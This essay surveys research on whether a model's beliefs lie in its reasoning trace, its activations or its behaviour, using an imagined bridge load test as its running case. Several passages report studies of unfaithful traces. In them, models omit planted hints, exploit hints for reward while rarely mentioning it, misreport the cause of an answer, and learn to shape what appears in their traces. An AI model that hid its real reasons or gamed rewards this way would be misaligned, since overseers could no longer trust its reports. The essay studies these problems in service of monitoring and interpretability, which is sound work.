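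Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), looked for the same problem without them. They asked models pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate conversations. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. This happened on 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, but on only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. The researchers suspect that the wording of a question biases the model towards yes or no, and that the model then writes reasons to match. They thought the evidence favoured this explanation over the model recalling different facts on different occasions.

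The same model that left out three in four planted hints almost never contradicted itself on ordinary comparisons. A low acknowledgment rate shows that a model can omit an influence when researchers supply one, but it does not reliably indicate how often this happens in normal use.

### A wrong reason and a right conclusion

Defenders of the trace have a good reply to most of this evidence, which is that a model can misreport why it reached a conclusion and still correctly report what it concluded. Acknowledgment rates measure only whether the model reports the why accurately. A juror, for example, may vote to convict because the defendant looks shifty, but sincerely explain the vote by pointing to the phone records. The juror is wrong about what caused the vote but still believes that the defendant is guilty.

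Suppose the engineer's message had mentioned that a retired inspector thought the bridge would pass. The model might be swayed by this, leave it out of the trace, and write a page of calculations that ends with "passes". The trace would be a bad explanation of how the model reached its answer, but the model could still believe that the bridge passes.

The reply is weaker when the hidden influence is a reason to give an answer but not to believe it. An inspector's opinion is some evidence about the bridge, but a model that has learned to seek reward might choose whichever option the grader rewards, even if its own reasoning favours another. If it then argues for the rewarded option, it misreports both its conclusion and the cause of its answer. Chen and colleagues' training experiments make this a practical worry. Young reports that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints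 for reward, they mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases. We can't distinguish such a model from the honest but mistaken juror by how often it acknowledges hints. We would need other evidence, such as how it answers when no reward is at stake.

Arcuschin and colleagues' paired questions raise another difficulty. If a model argues in one conversation that X is bigger than Y and in another that Y is bigger than X, each trace may correctly state the conclusion of its own run, but neither shows what the model believes across conversations. At best, then, the reply shows that a trace reveals an occurrent belief rather than a standing one.

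Even within one conversation, a trace is a good guide to a model's beliefs only if those beliefs change along with the text. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as its context grows. Earlier tests used questions with a right answer, so a model could look inconsistent just because it was bad at the task. This paper instead uses multiple-choice questions on which any option is acceptable, and checks whether the model's choice fits what came before and after. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did help, but it also increased the number of logical failures, so a model can keep its beliefs consistent with a text and still reason badly.

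### Whether stated reasons predict behaviour

If the reasons that models give had no connection with how they decide, reading them would not help anyone to predict what the models do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked a model, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and collected its answer and explanation. A second model then predicted what the first would say about a similar patient who differed in one or two respects. It made the prediction once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it. The researchers scored the improvement as

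gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain would be 30% of the possible improvement (0.09 / 0.30). Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 36.5%. Most tests used explanations the models wrote for users, but the researchers reached the same conclusion using reasoning traces.

This supports the trace, but less than it first appears to. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, and these worked nearly as well. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones, the largest difference for any family. Most of the benefit seems to come from having any sensible account of the answer, and only a few percentage points depend on the model's self-knowledge.

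Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men, when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The principle is hard to classify as either a cause or a conclusion, because GPT-5.2 gave it as the reason for its choice and also presented it as something it accepted. Its next decision suggests that it didn't accept the principle.

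Predictions improved least on moral dilemmas, by 6%, and most on diabetes diagnosis, by 42.8%. A technical question like the one about the bridge is closer to diabetes diagnosis. But the models in these tests had no obvious incentive to misreport their reasoning, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold if they had one.

### How much models still need to write down

The argument from layers applies only to problems that a model can't solve in one pass, and newer models can solve more in one pass than older ones. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that models were better at reasoning without a trace if they had lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, after their initial training. Some changes to the architecture had the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity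 is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), a LessWrong post by draganover, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. Developers lower perplexity to make models more capable, so models are likely to keep getting better at reasoning without a trace.

OpenAI's Astra model may be an example of an architectural change. According to a press report described by Hashim, Astra uses recurrent depth, which runs information through the same layers more than once before the model writes a token. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra can do at most twice as many dependent steps as GPT-4 before writing a token. A calculation with thousands of dependent steps would still have to pass through the trace, but some shorter ones no longer would.

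OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what appears in its trace. This matters more for intellectualism than the growth in silent reasoning does, because intellectualists trust what people say on the assumption that the speaker is sincere. A model that can adjust its trace on request could write one that doesn't reflect its reasoning, although it may not use this ability.

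### The verdict on the bridge

On this view, the model believes that the bridge passes its load test. It considered the measurements and reached its conclusion through reasoning that an engineer could dispute line by line. The probe's 0.9 for "fails" may reflect an association or a lingering doubt, but it isn't the model's belief. Diverting the lorries was a lapse, like Ben driving towards a bridge he knew was closed.

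The strength of this argument depends partly on how long the calculation is. The model probably had no verdict before it wrote the trace if the load test takes hundreds of dependent steps, but a current model could have reached one before the first word if the test takes only a few. In that case, the best argument for treating the trace as the model's belief no longer applies.

The comparison with Ben is also weaker than it looks, because Ben drove the old route out of habit, whereas planning a week's traffic takes thought. If the model wrote a second trace for the traffic plan and concluded in it that the bridge was unsafe, an intellectualist would have to choose between two considered judgments, with no obvious reason to prefer the first.

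## The case for the activations

To a representationalist, a belief is a stored state that causes both what a thinker says and what it does. A thinker can misspeak while that state stays the same, as when a tired driver says "left" and turns right. A representationalist can therefore ask what produced the two written judgments, whereas an intellectualist has to choose between them. The model got the bridge's measurements from the engineer's message, not from its training, so the state to look for is in its activations.

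### Beliefs as causes

In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) defend this picture against the dispositionalist Schwitzgebel. They object that a disposition can't make anything happen by itself. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, and a full explanation has to mention the structure that made it fragile. So a dispositionalist who wants beliefs to cause behaviour must say what underlies the disposition. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think no single kind of brain state corresponds to each belief, which leaves mental representations as the natural candidate. But a dispositionalist who accepts that representations cause the behaviour has more or less become a representationalist.

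Representationalists also argue from experiments. In 1956, Jerome Bruner and colleagues found that people sorted a deck of cards faster, and with fewer mistakes, when told to pile up the spades and clubs than when told to pile up the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. Both instructions pick out the same cards. A representationalist can explain the difference by the structure of what people had in mind, since the second instruction contains two negations, which take time to process. A dispositionalist who says that the two groups were disposed to sort at different speeds is only restating the result.

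In another experiment, from 1959, Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith paid people either $1 or $20 to tell others that a tedious task had been fun. The people who got $1 later said they had liked the task more than those who got $20. The usual explanation is that their belief that they had lied for almost nothing clashed with their belief that they were good people, so they changed their minds about the task. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that beliefs are particular states with effects of their own, many of which the believer never notices.

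These findings are about people, and a language model may not feel any discomfort when its beliefs clash. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use such psychological laws to define belief, so on a strict reading of their theory, a model's state would be a belief only if it followed similar laws. Their argument about causes applies more easily to models, because it requires only that some internal state explain both the model's words and its actions.

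Their theory also allows for more than one such state. They borrow an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street and the railway were parallel, and also that one ran north to south and the other east to west. Such beliefs can coexist if the mind stores them in separate fragments and consults them at different times. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that someone like Juliet has an egalitarian belief that she uses in speech and conscious planning, and a racist belief that affects low-level behaviour, such as crossing the street to avoid someone. Looking inside a thinker may therefore reveal two conflicting beliefs.

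### From activations to attitudes

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes what it would take to read beliefs off a network. The ideal is a "thought log", a running list of the system's attitudes. A chess program's log might show the goal of winning, then a judgment with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. A log for the bridge model would show whether it had ever judged that the bridge fails. Nobody can build a thought log yet, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

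A reasoning trace can resemble a thought log because it is written in sentences and often states goals and probabilities. Chalmers thinks a trace could serve as one in the best case, but that traces are too often unfaithful and incomplete.

Philosophers have two main ideas about what makes an internal state represent something. One is that a state represents cats if it carries information about them, by reliably occurring when cats are present. The other is that a state represents cats if the system uses it to produce behaviour that suits cats. Chalmers illustrates both with a network trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers could use a probe to detect from the network's activations whether there was a black piece on the square e4. When they changed the activations to the pattern for a white piece, the network made moves that suited a white piece. The probe showed that the activations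 carried the information, and the change in moves showed that the network used it.

A probe reading alone supplies only the first kind of evidence and doesn't show what attitude the model takes toward the content. A model might represent "the bridge fails" because it believes it, because it is supposing it, or because the engineer seems worried about it. Probes also need labelled examples, which are easy to find in Othello, where the state of the board is always known, but much harder to find for most questions about the world. And each probe covers only the question its builders chose, so it can't reveal a belief that nobody thought to look for.

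Chalmers suggests that we can set aside whether models have minds by using a broader category, in which even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. Unlike Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, this category doesn't tie belief to human psychology. But a "belief" in this broad sense may lack much of what makes human belief interesting.

### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

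Herrmann and Levinstein also prefer to look inside models, partly because the standard ways of getting honest answers from people don't work on them. Economists can pay someone according to how accurate their stated probability turns out to be. If the person says x, they receive 1 − (1 − x)² dollars when the event happens and 1 − x² dollars when it doesn't. Someone whose real degree of belief is p then expects to earn

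p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²)

which is highest when x = p. A person who is 90% sure expects 91 cents if they say 0.9 but only 75 cents if they say 0.5, so honesty pays. A language model can't receive the money and may not want it. On the other hand, researchers can read and alter every number in the network, and can restart it from the same state as often as they like, which nobody can do with a brain.

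Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like. Each is a matter of degree.

The first requirement is accuracy. On questions where the model ought to know the answer, the representation should usually be right, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. A representation that marked collapsed bridges as sound as often as standing ones would fail this requirement. But accuracy is not enough, because researchers have to test it on settled facts, where the true statements are largely the same ones that are easy to verify online or that most Westerners believe. An accurate probe could be detecting either of those properties instead of truth.

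Coherence requires a probe's readings to be logically consistent and to stay roughly the same when a claim is reworded. If a probe gives 0.9 for "the bridge fails", it should give about 0.1 for "the bridge doesn't fail". One earlier truth probe failed this test, with its accuracy falling from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not". Coherence isn't enough either, because the claims that are true in a consistent story also fit together.

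Uniformity means that the same method decodes the representation across subjects. A direction in the activations that separated true from false statements about cities, but not about numbers, would not meet this condition. Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence that the direction can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. They admit that the condition is partly for convenience. A model that tracked the truth differently for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would have no general method for reading them.

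The last condition is that the model must use the representation as a belief when it works out what to write. Suppose a probe could tell perfectly from a model's activations whether a bridge was unsafe, but changing those activations made no difference to anything the model wrote. The activations would contain the information, but it wouldn't be a belief. This condition is hard to test because the effects of a belief depend on what the model is trying to do. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs about the bridge, but they would write different things.

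Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four conditions. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, the running list of activations that each layer adds to, and on single attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention. Large models did well on accuracy. To test use, they added the probes' directions to the activations, a method called steering, and this reliably changed what the models did. Training probes on varied data also produced directions that were consistent across subjects, which suggests that some earlier failures of uniformity came from training probes on narrow data and not from the models.

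Mendozza and Søgaard found only moderate coherence. They measured it with calibrated probes, whose readings should match how often the statements are true, and by applying probes across datasets. Of their results, this one gives the least support for calling the bridge probe's 0.9 a degree of belief. If the same probe gave 0.9 for "the bridge fails" and 0.6 for "the bridge passes", the two numbers could not both be degrees of belief, because they add up to more than 1. An engineer would have to try several wordings before trusting any one reading. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) consider internal methods in general too fragile for this purpose and want researchers to start from behaviour instead.

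### Answers in the activations before the trace gives them

If beliefs cause speech, a belief should sometimes be detectable before the model states it. Boppana and colleagues looked for such beliefs in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps of reasoning.

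Three methods were tested for predicting the model's final choice at points along each trace: an attention probe, forced answering, and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that read only the text so far. Gemini was instructed not to solve the question itself, and to answer "N/A" unless the trace had shown which option the first model favoured. If the probe could predict the choice well before Gemini could, the first model had an answer that its trace hadn't yet disclosed.

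To measure this, they plotted each method's accuracy against position in the trace, fitted smooth curves, and compared the slopes in segments that each covered 5% of the trace:

gap = average of |slope for the probe − slope for the reader|

The slopes differ and the gap is large when the probe is accurate from the start and the reader slowly catches up, but the gap is close to zero when both improve together.

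| Model and test | Gap between probe and reader | Gap between forced answers and reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Much of the trace was performative on MMLU-Redux, the easier test, but on GPQA-Diamond DeepSeek-R1's internal answer and written reasoning developed together, as we would expect from the argument from layers. The probe was only about 68% accurate for DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond, because the researchers had trained it only on MMLU-Redux. A weak probe could miss an early answer and make the gap look smaller than it is. But forced answering, which needs no training, gave almost the same figure, so the probe's weakness probably isn't the main reason the gap was small. GPT-OSS still had a sizeable gap on GPQA-Diamond, so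 a test's difficulty doesn't fully explain the size of the gap.

The probe's predictions were also accurate enough to use as answers. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and took the probe's prediction as the answer, they kept 97% of the model's performance on MMLU-Redux and used 68% fewer tokens.

Linear probes, which read one token at a time, largely failed at the same task. Boppana and colleagues infer that the model updates its answer at particular tokens rather than keeping a copy at every one. Suppose a trace has 1,000 tokens and the model registers its answer at five of them. A linear probe at token 600 will probably find nothing, while an attention probe can learn to pick out the five. In principle, the attention probe might have been solving the questions itself, so the researchers trained another on random labels, and it scored only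 28%. A representationalist can accept that the answer is scattered across the trace, because the model's own attention can collect information from earlier tokens much as the attention probe does.

### Whether "wait" means anything

Reasoning traces often contain turns such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". If a model writes these when its answer is already fixed, they don't reflect real reconsideration. Boppana and colleagues checked DeepSeek-R1's traces on MMLU-Redux and found that in 215 of 522, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. In these traces, backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations occurred 2.0 times per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the rest. GPT-OSS showed the same pattern, with 5.3 per 100 steps in the confident traces and 9.6 in the rest.

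The researchers take this as a sign that the turns are genuine. That seems right for many of the turns, but the rate among confident traces was still almost half the rate among the others, so a single "wait" is poor evidence that the model is in doubt. The difference might also come partly from how hard the questions were, since a hard question could both lower the probe's confidence and lead to more reconsidering, without either causing the other.

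To test for a closer link, the researchers checked whether reconsiderations in the text came within ten steps of a large shift in the probe, defined as a change of at least 20 percentage points in its top probability between two steps. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after such a shift as elsewhere. The pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS gave mixed results, and changing the window or the threshold changed the findings considerably. The probe and the text therefore indicate uncertainty in the same traces, but not reliably at the same points.

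### Silence and contradiction

In most of these cases, the trace omits the answer found in the activations rather than contradicting it. Boppana and colleagues suggest that this omission results from how developers train reasoning models. Training rewards a correct final answer, and staying on topic and getting the facts right help the model produce one. The model gets no extra reward for revealing its answer early or for stopping once the answer is settled.

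The study also couldn't have found a case like the bridge at the end of a trace, because its probe is trained to predict the model's final answer. If the trace and the final answer both give "passes", a perfect probe of this kind will also output "passes", whatever else the model represents. To find a belief that contradicts the final answer, researchers need a probe trained on something else, such as which structures really failed. Even then, the probe may be detecting upcoming words rather than a belief.

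*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* looks for contradictions as well as silence, in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Its researchers used the logit lens, which takes the activations at some layer and runs them through the network's last stage, the one that normally produces probabilities for the next token. They counted a model as committed at a given step if the correct answer's probability was above 0.3, and counted the trace as having arrived if the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the text so far. The score for a trace is

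alignment = steps where the two agree / all steps

Suppose a trace has ten steps, the model commits to an answer at step 3, and the text gives the answer at step 8. The two measures disagree from step 3 to step 7 and agree on the other five steps, so the alignment is 50%.

Across seven sets of reasoning problems, the average was 61.9%. The figure varied far more with the problems than with the model, from over 90% on some tests to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning test called ProsQA. The researchers sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. The largest, at 58.0%, was confabulated continuation, in which the trace continues while the internal reading barely changes. Contradictory states made up 15.5%. These percentages are shares of the 168,302 times that one of the five detectors fired, and one step could trigger several, so the 58.0% is not the share of steps that were confabulated.

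The measure of commitment is seriously limited because it tracks only the correct answer, so a model firmly committed to a wrong answer counts as uncommitted. The measure for the text is cruder still, because a trace that merely lists the options counts as having reached the answer if the correct one is among them. The threshold matters less, since varying it between 0.1 and 0.5 hardly changed the average.

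The researchers also applied the label "confabulated continuation" broadly, to any mismatched step where the probability changed by less than 0.02. This includes steps where the text has already mentioned the answer and the internal reading is still low. About 85% of the steps with this label came from traces in which, by the study's own measure, the model had not committed two or more steps ahead of the text. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model settles early and keeps writing. Cutting a trace at one of the labeled steps did leave accuracy about 8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step, which independently supports the researchers' interpretation, but the labeled steps may simply tend to come later.

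The results on ProsQA raise a different problem. Models scored close to zero when they had to answer at once and over 94% when they could reason first, but the logit lens showed them settling on an answer long before it appeared in the text. If a model already had the answer, it should have been able to give it. Either the models needed the first few steps of the trace to find the answer, or the logit lens detected something less than an answer they could use.

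The figure for contradictions is probably too high for similar reasons. A model that is confident of the answer but hasn't written it yet can count as contradictory, even though nothing in its trace conflicts with that answer. Still, the study describes some real conflicts. On one physics question, Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct option, 1.58 metres per second, a probability of at least 0.89 throughout 15 steps. In its trace, however, the model calculated 0.5 metres per second and noted that this matched none of the options. This is closer to the bridge case than the confidence ratings that Yuan and colleagues collected, because the internal reading favours a particular rival answer. But the logit lens was measuring the probability of a letter, and a model can give the letter B a high probability without having any belief about the speed.

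Such conflicts may also be more common in some reasoning models. The share of contradictory states was 7.1% in Qwen2.5-32B and 28.9% in a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, while confabulated continuation fell from 57.6% to 37.4%.

### What the lorries add

A representationalist would say that the model believes the bridge fails, provided the 0.9 comes from a representation that meets the four conditions. The engineer could test the probe on structures whose fate she knows, on reworded questions, and on cranes and tunnels. The traffic plan already gives her some evidence that the model uses the representation, because it sends lorries another way, as a careful planner would if they believed the bridge was unsafe. If one internal state accounts for the plan, and the verdict in the trace was a slip or an attempt to please her, there is no reason to give the verdict equal weight.

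But something in the activations also produced the word "passes". If a second probe detected a representation of "the bridge passes" just as accurately, and the model used that representation whenever someone asked about the load test, the same argument would imply that this is a belief too. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would then say that the model holds both beliefs in separate fragments, and uses one to write its report and the other to route the traffic. To conclude that the model believes only "fails", the engineer would have to show that the state behind "passes" does little beyond producing that one sentence.

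## The case for behaviour

The engineer would have to ask the model for other decisions about the bridge to find out how much the state behind "passes" affects them. A dispositionalist would say that a stable pattern in those decisions is the belief, and that the trace and the activations are only evidence about it.

### Belief on the surface

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* (2025), calls this kind of view superficialism. It holds that what someone believes depends only on facts near the surface, such as what they do and would do, and not on how their brain or mind works underneath. On this view, believing that plaid dungarees are hideous means being disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, and to think less of the taste of a friend who does. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Something in an extravert's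 brain makes them outgoing, but being an extravert is just a matter of acting and reacting as extraverts do.

He supports this with an imaginary alien whose mind works as differently from ours as possible. The alien recoils from pictures of plaid dungarees and would buy a pair only as a joke. He suggests that most of us would say the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous. He also argues that we care about beliefs because we want to know what others will do, feel and conclude. If philosophers reserved the word "belief" for minds built like ours, we would need a new word for what we share with the alien, and that word would be more useful than "belief".

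One objection is that dispositions can't cause anything. Schwitzgebel replies that we still say a glass broke because it was fragile, so "she did it because she believed it" need not refer to a hidden cause. A critic could answer that the pattern is only a set of symptoms, like the cough and fever of flu, and that the belief is whatever produces them. But doctors can find the virus in every case of flu. If very different inner states can produce the same pattern, as in the alien's case, there is no comparable cause common to everyone who dislikes dungarees.

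Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience as part of the surface, so he thinks that a model without any could at best be a borderline believer. For practical purposes he proposes a second notion, belief* (with an asterisk), which leaves consciousness out. A model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it

- consistently says so when asked,
- often says so when the fact bears on something else,
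- rarely denies it or claims not to know,
- usually draws the obvious conclusions from it, and
- keeps doing all this unless it meets new evidence.

In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He judged that models of the time probably had no beliefs* on such matters, though they came closer to having them about common knowledge, such as the capital of France.

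### Beliefs that people disown

If conduct settles belief, people can have beliefs that they sincerely reject. David Hunter defended this conclusion in 2009. As Schwitzgebel reports, Hunter holds that to believe something is to act and react in ways that would achieve one's goals if it were true. Suppose a man accepts the statistics on air safety but always pays extra to go by train, and begs his children to do the same. On Hunter's account, the man may well believe that flying is dangerous. Hunter later called such a belief alienated, because the person who has it regards it as foreign.

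In *The Nature of Believing*, Hunter also denies that believing is a form of representing or that a belief is an inner cause of action. If he is right, a probe could at most find something that helps explain why a model has a belief.

Intellectualists reply that the states behind unreflective conduct are too crude to be beliefs, because they don't respond to evidence. Marley-Payne answers that the convictions people voice often don't respond to it either. He imagines someone named Rich, who sees nothing wrong with eating meat. Hearing about cruelty in the meat industry never changes what Rich says, but a visit to a slaughterhouse would. Deliberation doesn't always improve judgment. In a 1999 experiment, basketball experts who analysed their reasons before predicting a result were less accurate than experts who predicted without doing so.

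The states that guide unreflective behaviour do respond to some kinds of evidence. White students who shared a room with a black student became less biased over time. Ben, the driver who forgets that the bridge is closed, turns back when he sees the diversion signs. Marley-Payne concludes that both kinds of state respond to evidence imperfectly, and that any sufficiently sophisticated state that guides action in the right way is a belief.

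### One number behind sixteen answers

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett ascribe beliefs and desires together. In a recent version of this view by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and acts rationally. Smolin and Wilder tested this idea on nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

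The study used 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher average result. Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely something was, as a number, a range or a point on a five-point scale. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

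The other 12 prompts set terms for the decision. One told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%. Another offered a bet that gained two points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. A third said that missing a case would cost twice as much as a needless screening. A model that simply wants the best expected result should treat all three alike, because a gain or cost ratio of r corresponds to a threshold of

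t = 1 / (r + 1)

and r = 2 gives one third. The researchers also used ratios of 4, 9 and 19.

They then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, captures the model's degree of belief about each case. One version of their formula links z to the chance that the model acts:

logit P(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(t)]

Here logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), the intercept α is the model's general readiness to act, and the slope β measures how sharply its choices respond when z passes the threshold t. If z = 0.4, t = 1/3, α = 0 and β = 4, then logit(0.4) is −0.405 and logit(1/3) is −0.693, a difference of 0.288. Multiplying by 4 gives 1.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.76 that the model acts. With a slope of 1 the probability would be only 0.57, so the same belief would predict the model's action much less reliably.

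A flexible enough formula could encode any behaviour in one number, so the researchers required the chance of acting to rise steadily with z. In their main analysis, each prompt had its own intercept and slope, which they estimated from some of the cases. For new cases, they estimated z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

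The researchers scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the strongest models and much lower for weaker models, because their choices followed z only loosely. Weaker models also tended to need a higher z to accept a bet than to act on the equivalent threshold, an effect that largely disappeared in the strongest model. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate for types of decision and subject areas that the researchers had not used to fit the formula.

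If a model had one degree of belief for talking and another for deciding, using a second number for each case should have improved the predictions, but it made almost no difference. The researchers also checked whether decisions tracked the truth better than the inferred belief, z, as they might if a model knew more than z suggested. They found very little evidence of this in the most capable models.

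This is good evidence that strong models have something that works like a degree of belief. But the researchers told the model in every prompt to reason before answering, so they compared only answers that followed written reasoning. A model could have passed even if it would have chosen differently without reasoning. The researchers also scored only the final answers, so a model would not have lost marks if its trace reached a different conclusion from its answer.

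A belief can also change while the model reasons. In a second test of this kind, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write 20 stretches of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area and answer all 16 prompts after each one. They then used some answers to predict others. Answers that followed the same reasoning usually gave better predictions, sometimes much better, but answers that followed different reasoning about the same case typically still helped. A model therefore seems to start every conversation with part of its view and form the rest as it writes. To learn what the bridge model believes after its trace, the engineer should ask further questions in the same conversation.

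### Bets and reasons that don't fit

Other researchers have found models acting against their stated beliefs. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models for the probability of events listed on the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed each model the market's odds and asked it to bet. A model that puts an event's probability at 70% when the market odds imply 45% should bet that it will happen. The models' bets matched their stated beliefs at most 79% of the time in any setting, and in many settings the GPT models bet against their stated beliefs more than half the time.

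Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this, at least for GPT-4o and the two Gemini 2.5 models, which bet perfectly on a simple coin toss. A model might have revised its estimate after seeing the market's odds, but if it moved only part of the way towards the market's figure, it should still have bet on the same side, only less.

The bets were at least consistent. When the researchers changed the goal the models were supposed to maximise, the direction of the bets stayed much the same, with a correlation of about 85–90%. But a habit unrelated to the events could produce the same consistency. For instance, the sample prompt that Pal and colleagues published contains a single worked example in which the bettor backs "Yes", and a model that tended to copy it would bet consistently too. It therefore seems too quick to conclude, as someone who puts behaviour first might, that the bets reveal the model's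 belief and the stated probability does not reflect it.

Pal and colleagues tested nothing newer than Gemini 2.5, which probably explains some of the contrast with Smolin and Wilder's results. The more recent *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) still finds some incoherence. It applies a classic test, which looks for a set of bets that each seem fair by the model's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss. GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 forecasting questions for each of 100 combinations of a stock and a day. A trader could have exploited the contradictions in its answers for an average profit of about 0.2% of the money staked, and for at least 1% in six of the 100 combinations. Rounding can't account for these contradictions, but errors this small would rarely change a decision about where to send lorries.

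Choices can also be more orderly than the reasons a model gives for them. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between, for example, two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The models also had to name the attribute that mattered most. From 400 problems, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute:

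logit P(A) = β₀ + Σ βₖdₖ

Here dₖ is how many levels better drug A is on attribute k, and βₖ is the weight of that attribute. Suppose safety has a weight of 0.8 and efficacy 1.2, and drug A is two levels safer but one level less effective. Safety contributes +1.6 and efficacy −1.2. If β₀ is 0 and the drugs are otherwise equal, the model chooses A about 60% of the time because A is safer.

The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, but the attribute a model named matched the one the weights identified only 61.0% of the time. Near-ties explain part of the gap. In another analysis, the two disagreed 42% of the time when the top two attributes contributed almost equally and 11% of the time when one clearly contributed more.

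To see which account was better, Freedman and Toni deleted the information about one attribute in 314 cases where the accounts disagreed. The model's choice changed in 59.2% of cases when they deleted the attribute that the weights picked out, and in 36.0% when they deleted the attribute the model had named. An observer who had studied the model's past choices would therefore often give a better account of what it was responding to than the model gave. But giving priority to safety is more like a preference than a belief about how things are, and Freedman and Toni claim only a weak, local kind of "superficial belief".

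### Actors, liars and people-pleasers

An actor may wear plaid dungarees on stage every night, praise them warmly, and still think they are hideous. Schwitzgebel accepts this because he thinks dispositions hold only when other things are equal, and a performance is an unusual circumstance. The actor's conduct off stage shows what they believe. Excuses like this need a limit, or we could explain away any behaviour that didn't fit. Schwitzgebel's rough rule is to reject an excuse if it would make the claim about someone's dispositions useless for prediction.

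It is less clear when a language model is not playing a role. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training the model on documents asserting that Qwen3 believes a certain false claim. The model then acted as though it believed the claim only when its opening instructions identified it as Qwen3. A superficialist can say that the model as a whole lacks the belief, since it doesn't act this way without the name. But people who only use the model under that name would see consistent behaviour, and they could reasonably ascribe the belief to the character it plays.

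Liars usually act on the truth when it matters to them. A dealer who swears that a car is safe may still refuse to let his daughter drive it. But if a liar would never slip in any situation, someone who identifies belief with outward behaviour has to say that the liar believes the lie. Schwitzgebel can point to the liar's private thoughts, but belief* leaves those out. A defender of belief* could reply that a truth which would never affect anything a model did is not worth calling its belief. Nobody can observe a model in every situation, so activations are still useful for predicting what it would do in untested ones.

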